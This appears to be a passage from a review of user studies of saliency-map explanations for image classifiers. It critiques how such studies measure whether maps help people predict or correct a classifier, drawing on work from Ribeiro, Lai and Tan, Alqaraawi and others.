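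Three method papers from 2026 illustrate the problem. The abstract of *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) mentions a "human study", and that of Prabhakaran and colleagues mentions a "user study" of MorphoSHAP. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) recruited 200 people for *Disentangling Hallucinations* but did not mention them in the abstract. The second search would have found none of these papers. The first would have found only the last, because the other two abstracts contain neither "XAI" nor "explainable AI". Work on saliency maps can therefore be missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

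The denominator also includes some papers that don't need an experiment with people. Suh and colleagues concede that a scientist may use an explanation to discover a principle that other experts can then check directly, though they believe such cases are a small minority. They add that even a tenfold error in their search would raise the rate only to 7%.

Some surveys examine each of a few hundred papers instead of searching abstracts for a phrase, which probably explains much of the gap between 0.7% and Nauta's 20%. These surveys have weaknesses too. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. They then answered 25 randomly chosen paper-and-question pairs themselves and agreed with the model on 22 (88%). That is a fair result for a survey of broad trends, but a 12% error rate is large compared with a finding of 11%, and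 25 pairs are too few to show how accurate the model was on the question about user studies.

They repeated the procedure for CVPR 2025, the main computer vision conference and so the closest of these venues to saliency maps, and found that 19% of papers had a user study. They identified 79 relevant papers there, but the published fraction, 0.192, matches 5 out of 26 and no whole number out of 79. The fractions for nearly all the other questions also fit a total of 26. The higher rate for computer vision may therefore be based on five papers.

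In the main survey, about 111 of the 617 papers (18%) were primarily about saliency maps or other ways of assigning importance to inputs. If these papers included user studies as often as the rest, about a dozen of them did. Müller's review covers 68 user studies of saliency maps, but because it covers only user studies, it can't show what share of saliency methods have been tested.

### Studies that can't answer the question

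A paper may also count as tested even if its test could not have shown that the explanation helps. In *Position*, a call for better user studies, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that included a user study. This is almost five times the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, which is further evidence that Suh and colleagues' figure is too low. But Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the studies had weaknesses such as poor reproducibility, no baseline comparison or no placebo explanations, and that the participants and settings were little like those in real use.

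The missing comparisons can change what a study concludes about saliency maps. Suppose participants answer 70% of questions correctly with one method's maps and 60% with another's. Without a no-map baseline, the first method looks like a success even if people would have scored 75% with no map. A placebo map is a plausible-looking map made without reference to the classifier, such as a warm-coloured patch over the most prominent object. If it raises scores or trust as much as the real map does, the benefit came from having something colourful to look at, or from a hint about where the object is.

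Suh and colleagues found other defects in the 128 papers they reviewed. Thirteen did not state how many people took part. Many did not describe the participants' expertise or their relationship to the authors, so readers can't rule out that the participants were the authors' colleagues. In some questionnaires, participants simply answered yes or no to whether an explanation was explainable. In others, they chose between the new method and a plainly worse alternative. The share of papers with an informative test must therefore be smaller than the share with any test.

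### Money and time

The usual excuse for skipping user studies is cost. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid them because they are slower and more expensive, though they call this suggestion anecdotal. Payments to lay participants are modest. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one scenario at about $50. At that price, testing five methods and a no-map baseline in two scenarios would cost about $600. Kares and colleagues paid 175 people £6 each, or £1,050 in total.

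Such sums are enough only if the effect is fairly large. Detecting an effect half the size takes roughly four times as many participants, which would raise the payments for a study the size of Kares and colleagues' to about £4,200. That is still a small amount for a research group that trains neural networks. But the payments exclude the researchers' time, which may better explain why such studies are rare. Researchers have to design the task, try it out, obtain ethical approval and discard careless answers, whereas a program can score a thousand saliency maps overnight.

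A study of maps for chest X-rays needs people who read chest X-rays, and these specialists are few, busy and expensive. Suh and colleagues saw the effects of this in several papers that had only two or three domain experts, and in many others that used college students in place of the pilots, doctors or security analysts who were supposed to benefit. Cost can explain why so few doctors take part in these studies, but it poorly explains the lack of tests with anyone at all, particularly for photographs of trains and dogs, which any adult can judge.

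### Automatic metrics

Authors can also publish without a user study because reviewers accept other evidence. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness, five times the share with a user study. More papers proposed a new evaluation metric (17%) than reported a user study. An automatic metric needs no ethical approval, gives the same score each time and makes it easy to compare a new method with ten old ones. The paper introducing MorphoSHAP, for example, relies on scores for inserting and deleting image regions across five image datasets and three networks.

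The survey gives little support for the idea that metrics directly discourage user studies. A paper can include both, and at CVPR 2025 faithfulness tests and user studies were both somewhat more common than at the three machine-learning conferences. Metrics probably matter less directly, by setting the minimum that a paper needs for acceptance. An author who has met that minimum gains little from another experiment that could go badly.

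The metrics are used less often outside publications. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of post-hoc explanations. Only 12 had used a quantitative metric to check whether their explanations were correct, 15 had compared them with expert knowledge, and 4 had run a user study. Fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty. Moshkovitz and colleagues take these answers as a sign that practitioners ignore the metrics because nobody has shown that they are relevant to real work. This interpretation is plausible but far from established, because the sample is small and about 70% academic.

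### Two research communities

User studies are a standard tool in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use technology. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that these studies are more common at HCI conferences, which their survey leaves out. Some of the apparent scarcity therefore arises because one community invents the methods and another tests some of them later. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviewed user studies by researchers from both communities and still found only 97 core papers over five years.

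The researchers who test saliency methods have not kept up with those who invent them. In the machine-learning survey, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and each method usually has settings that change the map. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) describes a 2023 workshop organised to give visibility to practical uses of explanations. Srinivas and his co-organisers were surprised by how few papers on applications they received. Researchers follow the rewards of their field, which go mainly to new methods. For this reason, Moshkovitz and colleagues ask reviewers to recognise evaluation design as a contribution in itself.

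Ignorance of the problem is a less convincing explanation. Miller and colleagues criticised the field in 2017 for neglecting people, and 11 of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues selected cite that criticism. Six of the 11 had a human evaluation, almost exactly the same rate as among the other selected papers. Eleven papers are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that researchers can know of the call for user studies, and even cite it, without changing their practice.

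### Maps that seem to explain themselves

Some authors see no need to test their explanations with people. Among the papers without such a test, Suh and colleagues found several whose authors considered their system explainable by design. Other authors had trained the system on data from people, or compared its output with human labels, and treated that as enough. Many implied that an explanation was obviously clear because it was short or in plain language. Suh and colleagues respond that an explanation is like a signal, and sending a signal doesn't prove that anyone received it. They also cite evidence that experts can be greatly overconfident about explanations they helped design.

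Saliency maps encourage this belief more than most explanations do. They require no reading, and when the red area is on a dog, the network seems to have recognised the dog for the right reason. Yet the crisp maps of guided backpropagation hardly depend on the class, so a map can look convincing without being informative about the class.

User satisfaction is weak evidence as well. Of the 34 people in the practitioner survey, 15 said that explanations had helped them significantly and another 11 said moderately. Eight people in the same group had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey, and that earlier research found data scientists who were enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood. The belief that maps are self-explanatory persists partly because the people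 who hold it seldom run experiments that could disprove it.

### No agreed purpose

Researchers need to know what an explanation is for before they can choose a task for a user study, and each goal calls for a different experiment. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 11% of papers formally defined the explanation's goal. Their 34 practitioners could each have more than one goal; 20 wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug a model.

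*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog signed only "Jessica", makes the same complaint and proposes a remedy from decision theory. Under this proposal, anyone who introduces a method should name a decision, the uncertain fact that determines whether the decision succeeds, and a rule for scoring the result. For example, a doctor might have to decide whether to treat a patient without knowing whether the patient would recover, and the decision would be scored by the patient's outcome.

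A program computes a saliency map from the picture and the model, so by Jessica's analysis, an ideal reasoner who already has the picture and knows how pictures relate to outcomes learns nothing more about the outcome from the map. Real people can still benefit, because the map may help them notice something in the picture they would have missed. But what the picture can contribute to the decision limits how much they can improve. Jessica therefore recommends calculating that limit before recruiting anyone. If even an ideal reasoner would decide hardly any better with the picture than without it, a study that finds no benefit reveals little about the map.

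Deep learning produced successful designs long before a theory of why they worked, but it had a clear signal of progress that explainable AI lacks. Moshkovitz and colleagues point to this difference in reply to the objection that a shared purpose may emerge from practice. In deep learning, they argue, anyone could see the error rate fall. Srinivas makes the same point with ImageNet, on which everyone agreed that a better score meant better computer vision.

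The reply is persuasive about the field as a whole, but it doesn't excuse individual teams from testing their maps. A team that claims its maps help people predict a classifier's output can ask people to make those predictions, even if other researchers haven't agreed that prediction is the goal. Vague purposes better explain which tests researchers choose than why they run so few. If a paper never specifies what people should be able to do with a map, the obvious experiment is to ask whether they like it.

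### What recent method papers ask participants

The study by Bhusal and colleagues is a good example because it is careful in several respects and concerns CNNs. They wanted to know whether a change in training improves gradient maps. They trained one version of each network in the ordinary way. They trained a second adversarially, using pictures with small alterations designed to cause errors. For a third, they combined adversarial training with a step that blurs the feature maps in an early layer.

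The participants were 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each saw maps for 20 pictures, ten from FMNIST (clothing images) and ten from CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Three versions of the network each produced a map for every picture, and the students saw the resulting 60 maps in random order without knowing which version had produced which. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether, based on the map, they trusted the classification. At the end, they saw the three versions' maps side by side and picked the easiest to understand.

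| Training | Accuracy, FMNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Sufficiency | Trust | Picked as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 90.9% | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 79.9% | 80.5% | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 80.8% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that people find the third version's maps more sufficient and trustworthy, and the ratings support this. But the ratings are rather worrying alongside the accuracy figures from another part of the paper, because students expressed more trust in the classifications of networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures. The adversarially trained networks resist deliberate tampering far better, so they deserve more trust in some circumstances, but the students couldn't learn from the maps what those circumstances were.

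The students' comments suggest that they were judging how well each map matched the picture. They called the ordinary maps too noisy and praised the blurred version because it "better matches the object". But they had no independent way to know what the network had used, and a faithful map from a network that relied on rails would match the train badly. The study also had no condition without a map and no placebo map, so its results can rank the three kinds of map by appeal but cannot show that any of them helped. The students made 3,900 judgements of maps in total, and with similar effort they could have judged whether each classification was right.

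Bilgiç and colleagues asked participants a question with a right answer. They studied vision-language models rather than CNN classifiers. These models match pictures to text, so a user can request a map for any word. Often the map for an absent object highlights a present one. For example, the map for "cat" may highlight a dog. To correct this, their method removes from the text query whatever it shares with related concepts. They tested the method with 1,500 maps of pictures containing at least two kinds of object, half with the correction and half without. The 200 participants said which class the model was focusing on and rated their confidence. After learning the correct class, they rated their trust in the explanation.

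The correction raised all three measures. Accuracy is the most informative because participants' answers can be wrong. The correct class is presumably the one named in the query, so the task measures whether people can tell from a map which class the model was asked to look for. A map that outlines both animals would fail, which makes the task a useful test of a known defect. It doesn't test whether people can predict the model's next answer or notice its mistakes. Participants rated their trust after seeing the correct answer, so those who had guessed correctly may have trusted the map more for that reason.

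Prabhakaran and colleagues report that participants found MorphoSHAP's explanations easy to use and preferred them to those of standard methods. Three papers are too few to represent the year's research. All three studies recruited people, but their main questions were which map people preferred, how much they trusted it and what they thought it highlighted. A method could do well on all of these without making its users better at predicting, checking or correcting a classifier.

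## User tests up to 2020, on simple models and on CNNs

By 2020, researchers had run several large experiments on whether explanations help people predict, correct or use a model. Most of the models were much simpler than a CNN. Some had as few as two inputs, and others used only word counts. The tests on CNNs mostly asked people to read or compare maps, until Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people to predict the outputs of VGG-16.

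### Two visible weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a model that estimates apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. It is a linear regression, so its estimate is a weighted sum:

price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + w × square feet

Here w is a fixed price per square foot. One version of the model used only these two inputs, and another added six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw a black box that gave only its estimate. The two-input and eight-input versions gave the same rounded estimates for ordinary apartments, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

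The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Each person practiced on ten apartments and then evaluated twelve new ones. People with a model guessed its estimate of the selling price, saw its actual estimate, and then gave their own.

People who saw two weights predicted the model's output best, people who saw none did less well, and people who saw eight did worst. But seeing two weights did not make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates.

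The model priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. The most surprising result was that people who could see that weight corrected the estimate less than people who saw a black box, even though they had the best chance of noticing the problem. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

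Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload was the cause, and that people busy with the weights may have overlooked the odd layout. Two further experiments support this. People corrected the model's mistakes better if they had estimated the prices themselves before they saw the model. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

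Researchers claim that saliency maps help people predict a model's output and judge whether it is correct. In these experiments, the same presentation made people better at predicting the model's output but worse at correcting its mistakes, so success at the first task does not imply success at the second.

### Highlighted words

Explanations of text classifiers look more like saliency maps, because they often highlight the words that influenced the answer. Kulesza and colleagues studied such explanations for years. In their 2010 study, described in the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), 74 people with no machine learning experience corrected a text classifier using software that highlighted words. The researchers measured how much the classifier's accuracy improved.

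Their later program, EluciDebug, sorts e-mails with a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up a weight for each word in the message. A word's weight depends on how much more often it occurs in one folder than in another. EluciDebug shows the words behind each decision, and the user can add or remove words to change later decisions (*Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, 2019). According to *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), it helped people understand the system's logic and adapt it to their needs more quickly.

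Part of that success may come from the controls, which let users delete an irrelevant word the program relies on and see what happens. Users have no comparable way to delete rails from VGG-16 when a saliency map highlights the rails beneath a train in red.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, tested explanations made of highlighted words, using a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94.0% of held-back posts but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects, because it relied on message headers and the names of frequent posters. A second version, trained on cleaned posts, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. People recruited online compared LIME's explanations for the two versions and were good at choosing the one that would work better on new material. In another test,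 people marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages.

Alqaraawi and colleagues object that neither test included a group without explanations or a check for statistical significance. The objection is fair, because people asked to clean a plain list of common words might also have deleted names and headers.

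*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) did include such a group. Participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented, a task at which people do no better than chance. A linear classifier classified 87% of the reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 online workers, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer. In some conditions, the ten words with the largest weights appeared in shades of blue.

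| What people saw with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The answer and shaded words | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Shading words without showing the classifier's answer raised participants' accuracy only slightly. Even that improvement may have come from the practice examples. One participant noticed "my" shaded in a fake review during practice and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

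The rise from 61.9% to 72.5% is much larger, but it doesn't show that people learned to tell good answers from bad ones. Because the classifier was far more accurate than the participants, anything that made them accept more of its answers would make them more accurate. With shaded words, they accepted 78.7% of its answers. If they had chosen which answers to accept at random, they would have been right about 71% of the time (0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13), close to the 72.5% they scored.

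Lai and Tan also tested a placebo by shading the same number of randomly chosen words. People then accepted 73.4% of the classifier's answers, significantly more than with no shading. The real shading increased acceptance further, so it also mattered which words were shaded. But people shown the real shading did not accept correct answers significantly more often than incorrect ones. In this experiment, shading made people rely more on a classifier that was usually right, but the same increase would have been over-reliance with a worse classifier.

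### Why success may not carry over

Alqaraawi and colleagues doubt that the result generalises, because a person can predict the output of the two-input apartment model with one or two multiplications but can't do the same for VGG-16.

The simple models also use the same weights for every input. A bathroom adds $350,000 to the predicted price of every apartment, and a word has the same weight in every e-mail, so someone who learns a weight from one example can use it for the next. A saliency map for a CNN describes only one picture. The derivative at a given pixel changes from picture to picture, and how much a horse's legs contribute can depend on what else is visible.

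A third obstacle is that the inputs of the simple models have names. "Bathrooms" and "my" mean the same thing wherever they appear, so a person can state a rule and apply it. A red patch on a horse's leg in a saliency map has no label, so the viewer has to guess which feature it marks and then recognise that feature in a new picture at another size and angle.

The failures seen with simple models may carry over to CNNs more readily than the successes. Overlooking an odd apartment or trusting an answer because of random highlighting depends more on human attention than on the model's design. Still, a saliency map takes far less effort to read than eight regression weights, so overload might be a smaller problem with CNNs, though only tests with images can settle this.

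### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran the best-known early test with images. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The classifier was only partly a CNN. Ribeiro and colleagues passed each photograph through Google's Inception network only as far as its first pooling layer. They then trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, on the resulting values.

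Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten photographs that a classifier had labelled as wolves or huskies. Eight labels were right, although Alqaraawi and colleagues describe all ten as incorrect. The classifier mislabelled a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's maps for the same photographs.

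| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half the students had thought of snow before seeing any map, because the two mistakes suggested it. The maps probably helped most of the others, but without a control group, the study can't show how much. Every student also got a second look at the photographs, and being asked the same questions twice may have suggested that the first answers were wrong. Still, thirteen more students thought of snow the second time, which would be a large change for a second look alone to produce.

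The fall in trust is harder to interpret. The students never saw maps for a good classifier, so they might have lost trust in that one too. The fault was also unusually easy to see, because it was a single spurious cue with an everyday name, in a fixed part of the picture. Other researchers have since repeated the husky and wolf task, but the original result is good evidence only that maps can reveal a fault this obvious.

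### Were there really no tests on CNNs?

Selvaraju and colleagues included two tests of saliency maps for CNNs with people in their paper on Grad-CAM, and also described both in a short paper in 2016. Both tests used VGG-16, the design that Alqaraawi and colleagues later chose. The other network in the tests was AlexNet, an older and less accurate CNN. In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues mistakenly believed that nobody had tested saliency maps for CNNs with users. They had probably missed this work, since their reference list contains no paper on Grad-CAM.

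In one test, 43 online workers saw maps made from photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, and had to say which of the two each map depicted. They did not need to understand the network to do this. They were right for 61.23% of the Guided Grad-CAM maps and 44.44% of the guided backpropagation maps, while guessing would give 50%. The result confirms that guided backpropagation is poor at separating classes, but people also misread almost four in ten of the Guided Grad-CAM maps.

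In the other test, which was closer to a practical decision, 54 workers compared a map from AlexNet with a map from VGG-16 and rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (AlexNet clearly better) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly better). VGG-16 was in fact better, with an average precision of 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers could not judge by the networks' answers. The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

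This design partly makes up for the missing no-map baseline. If both networks give the same correct answer, a person without maps has no reason to prefer either, so the average should be close to zero. The maps must therefore have influenced the workers. But the test involved only one pair of networks, and the better network's maps may just have looked tidier. Tidiness is not a reliable sign of accuracy, judging by the trust ratings in Bhusal and colleagues' experiment.

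*Grad-CAM++* (2017), which introduced a variant of Grad-CAM, describes a third test on VGG-16. Thirteen people with no knowledge of the field saw 250 photographs, each with one map from each method, and chose the map that better described the object. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points and Grad-CAM 56.08, and the methods performed about equally in the remaining third of cases. The paper treats these votes as a measure of trust in the network, but the participants judged how well a map fitted an object. *SS-CAM* (2020) describes a similar test with ten people and six maps per photograph.

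A narrower version of the 2020 claim fits these studies better. None measured whether maps help people predict a CNN's answers or notice its mistakes, and none had a group that did the same task without maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested a much more demanding claim than these studies did, though they were not the first to show people saliency maps from a CNN.

### Sixty-four people and VGG-16

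Alqaraawi and colleagues trained VGG-16 further on PASCAL VOC but stopped before it reached its best possible performance, to see whether people could learn its weaknesses as well as its strengths. Its average precision on new pictures was 0.74 out of 1.

The 64 participants had a technical background. The experiment had a 2 × 2 design with four groups. Half of the participants saw saliency maps. Half of those who saw the maps, and half of those who did not, saw bar charts of the network's ten highest class scores. Participants received £8, plus £0.50 for every correct prediction.

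Each person worked through the same 14 task pictures, seven for "cat" and seven for "horse". Each task picture came with twelve similar pictures from the training set, labelled with the network's result. The network had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. The researchers found similar pictures by comparing the values in the network's second-to-last layer.

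The groups with maps saw an LRP map beside each of the twelve examples, but nobody saw one for the task picture. A map of the task picture might have given away the answer. Participants therefore had to apply what they had learned from the examples to a new picture. They listed features that the network seemed to respond to and those it seemed to ignore, predicted whether it would recognise a cat or horse in the task picture, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale.

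Small pilot studies shaped many of these choices. Most pilot participants preferred LRP's outlines to LIME's patches. Participants got confused when the class kept changing, so the researchers used only two classes. They could hardly predict the outcome for pictures with scores close to the threshold, and found pictures with high scores too easy, so the researchers chose task pictures from the middle range. The experiment therefore gave the maps a reasonable chance of helping, because it used a map type people liked, similar examples and pictures of moderate difficulty.

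People with maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without maps (p = 0.045). The bar charts of class scores had no significant effect (p = 0.169), alone or combined with the maps. Confidence hardly differed between the groups (p = 0.770), and the typical participant was "slightly confident".

The improvement of 5.6 percentage points equals 0.8 of a picture out of 14, worth about 40 pence in bonus payments. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 11 points, so the true benefit could be almost nothing or about twice the measured one. Everyone saw the same 14 pictures, and the analysis accounts for chance differences between people but not between pictures, so two or three unusual photographs could have produced much of the effect.

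### A constant answer would have scored 71%

The selection of task pictures makes the scores look even worse. Each of the two classes had three true positives, two false positives and two false negatives, for a total of 14 pictures. The network reported the animal in all ten true and false positives, so a person who always answered "it will be recognised" would have been right ten times out of 14.

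| Way of answering | True positives (6) | False positives (4) | False negatives (4) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "it will be recognised" | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 (71%) |
| Tossing a coin, on average | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 (50%) |
| Assuming that the network is right | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 (43%) |
| Participants, on average | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 8.1 (58%) |

On average, both groups scored lower than they would have by giving the same answer for every picture. Participants didn't know the proportions in the test, but they had a clue from the examples, because the network had reported the animal in nine of every twelve. Always choosing that more common outcome would have beaten the average participant with maps by one and a half pictures.

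Both groups saw the same pictures, so this doesn't invalidate the difference between them. But it means that 60.7% isn't evidence of a working understanding of the network. With six more true negatives, always giving the same answer would have scored only 50%.

Assuming that the network is right gives a low score because the researchers chose to include many errors. Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate the system on difficult pictures. An equally good explanation is that participants had no reason to expect more than half of the network's answers to be wrong.

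### Two sets of figures for the errors

The paper gives two different pairs of figures for how often people correctly predicted the network's errors. In the results, they predicted 46.9% of the false positives and 36.7% of the false negatives, compared with 79.4% of the true positives. In the conclusion, the error figures are 49.2% and 43.8%. All four error figures are below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

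The lower pair covers all participants. Weighted by the number of pictures of each kind, 79.4%, 46.9% and 36.7% average 57.9%, exactly halfway between the scores with and without maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues do not explain the higher pair, but it fits the participants who saw maps. If it is theirs, their overall score of 60.7% implies 79.6% for the true positives, almost the same as the 79.4% for all participants.

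If this reading is correct and the two halves were equal in size, people without maps predicted 79.2% of the true positives, 44.6% of the false positives and 29.6% of the false negatives. Nearly all the benefit of the maps would then have been on images the network got wrong, especially those where it missed the animal. That would be encouraging, because anticipating errors is one of the main reasons to want an explanation.

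Alqaraawi and colleagues judged the maps for animals the network missed to be almost useless because they usually highlight very little. A nearly empty map may have helped people recognise the kind of picture on which the network fails, but the experiment can't confirm this. The researchers did not fully balance the order of the tasks and had no true negatives, so they draw no conclusions about particular kinds of outcome.

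### People named what the maps could mark

The maps had a much clearer effect on what people wrote. Two of the researchers sorted the features that participants thought the network responded to. One group contained features that a map could mark in a particular place, such as ears, legs, fur, outlines or a saddle, and the other contained general properties, such as background, colour, contrast or blur. Features that a map could mark made up 83.9% of those mentioned by people with maps and 54.6% of those mentioned by people without them. For horses, people with maps wrote more often about legs, tails, bellies and outlines, and less often about colour and background.

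The effect is large, but it does not clearly show that people understood the network better. The researchers did not check whether the network relied on the features that people named. A placebo map with red on a horse's legs might have led people to write "legs" just as often. The result shows that people looked at the highlighted areas and believed they mattered.

Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that saliency maps might lead people to neglect properties of the whole picture, such as brightness and contrast. People without maps may make the opposite error and blame the darkness of a photograph when brightness had nothing to do with the result. In either case, the maps greatly changed what people noticed but had very little effect on what they could predict.

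### Beyond explanations of single pictures

Alqaraawi and colleagues list several limits of their study. It covered two classes, one network and one saliency method, and other combinations might give different results. The participants had a technical background, but the researchers did not control for their knowledge of machine learning. Sessions were meant to last at most 40 minutes, and people might learn more from a large collection of maps over days or weeks. The experiment is one of four user studies in Alqaraawi's doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (2022), which still concludes that the maps improve prediction only moderately.

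They mainly recommend looking beyond explanations of single pictures, because a map shows where the evidence was in one photograph, and predicting the next answer requires knowing how the network behaves in general. They suggest adding a measure of how strongly a class depends on a feature across many pictures, such as how much "cat" depends on a visible nose. They point to a method by Kim and colleagues that measures how sensitive a class such as "zebra" is to a concept such as stripes. They also propose showing overall properties such as brightness and contrast beside the map, and studying which examples people should see, since nobody can inspect thousands of maps.

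Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *One Explanation is Not Enough* that one saliency map may not be enough to explain how a CNN classifies even a single picture, because the CNN can often classify it confidently from any of several separate regions. They drew these regions as a graph that shows how the network's confidence falls as patches are removed. In a study with 100 people, participants chose which of two partly covered pictures the network would classify more confidently. Those who saw the graph did better than those who saw ordinary saliency maps.

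## Experiments in which people predict the classifier's output

Alqaraawi and colleagues measured a gain of 5.6 percentage points in prediction accuracy with one saliency method on one network. Other researchers have since run prediction experiments with more methods, harder classes and different tasks. Their results range from a loss of 10 points to a gain of more than 20.

### Guessing the wrong label

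Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed 150 online workers pictures that an ImageNet classifier had labelled incorrectly. Workers saw a picture with its correct label, were told that the classifier had given a different one, and tried to pick the classifier's label from five options. The other four options were random classes from ImageNet's 1,000. In one condition, workers also saw five saliency maps of the picture, one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from Extremal Perturbation. The three Extremal Perturbation maps left 20%, 40% and 50% of the picture visible and blacked out the rest.

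In the first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with maps and 81% without. The two conditions used different sets of 100 pictures, so the set without maps may have been easier. The sets had different mixes of error types, but this explains little of the gap, because workers without maps would still have scored about 79% with the other set's mix. Another weakness was that 36 of the 45 workers took part in both conditions.

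The second experiment fixed both problems by using the same 200 new pictures in each condition and separate groups of workers. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without. Only 42 workers saw maps and 63 did not, and the statistical test did not account for differences between workers, so a few careless people could have contributed to the gap. Still, similar drops in accuracy in both experiments are hard to explain by chance.

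Shen and Huang sorted the pictures by the probable cause of the error, and most of the loss came from one type.

| Probable cause of the error (second experiment) | Pictures | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the object resembles another class | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The classifier named another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The whole object resembles another class | 112 | 84% | 66% |
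| The surroundings usually go with another class | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| ImageNet's own label is wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

They suggest that the maps may not be accurate enough, especially where the classifier fails, or that the format conveys too little. A more specific reason may be the design of the task. When four of the five options are random, a worker can often find the classifier's answer by choosing the label that looks most like the picture, without knowing anything about the network. This works best when the whole object resembles another class, and in those cases workers scored 84% without help. A map that blacks out most of an animal draws attention to a fragment rather than the overall resemblance. Similarly, when the classifier reports a shower curtain in a bathroom that has none, the best clue is the whole room.

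The small gains in the first two rows fit this explanation, because in those cases it helps to know which part of the picture mattered. But the gains were not significant, and Shen and Huang did not test it. Seeing five maps at once may also have been too much for workers who earned $0.05 per picture. Shen and Huang acknowledge that the maps may have interfered with one another and that a single well-chosen map might have worked better.

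The workers had no chance to learn how the classifier behaved before they guessed its output. The experiment shows that saliency maps can make people's guesses less accurate, but it doesn't test whether people can learn to predict later outputs by studying the maps.

### Fifteen examples and a test

Colin and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people predict a classifier's output. They recruited 1,150 people online, paid each $1.40, and kept the 723 who passed every check. The checks included a practice task, a quiz on the instructions, and test pictures whose answers were still on the screen. There were three scenarios with eight groups in each, or about 30 people per group. In each scenario, six groups saw maps from different methods, one saw no maps, and one saw placebo maps that marked whatever was visually conspicuous.

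Every participant went through three rounds. In each round, they studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, the maps. They then predicted which of two classes the classifier would choose for each of seven new pictures. They could still look at the five examples, but the researchers, like Alqaraawi and colleagues, hid the maps of the new pictures, because a method that simply encoded the classifier's output in its colours would let people score 100% without understanding the classifier.

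They report the result as a Utility score:

Utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

A Utility score of 1 means that the maps made no difference. The score is calculated for each of the three rounds and combined into one figure, which is close to the ratio of the average accuracies with and without maps. For example, people trained with Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three rounds, an average of 82.5%. People without maps were right 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% of the time, an average of 61.6%. The Utility is therefore about 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34.

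### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The first scenario repeats the husky and wolf problem, with a network trained to rely on the background. The second uses leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so participants would have to learn from the network which details matter. The third uses ResNet-50 and two ImageNet classes that it often confuses, the red fox and the kit fox. In the animal scenarios, the network got half of the pictures wrong, so a person who merely named the animal correctly would score 50%.

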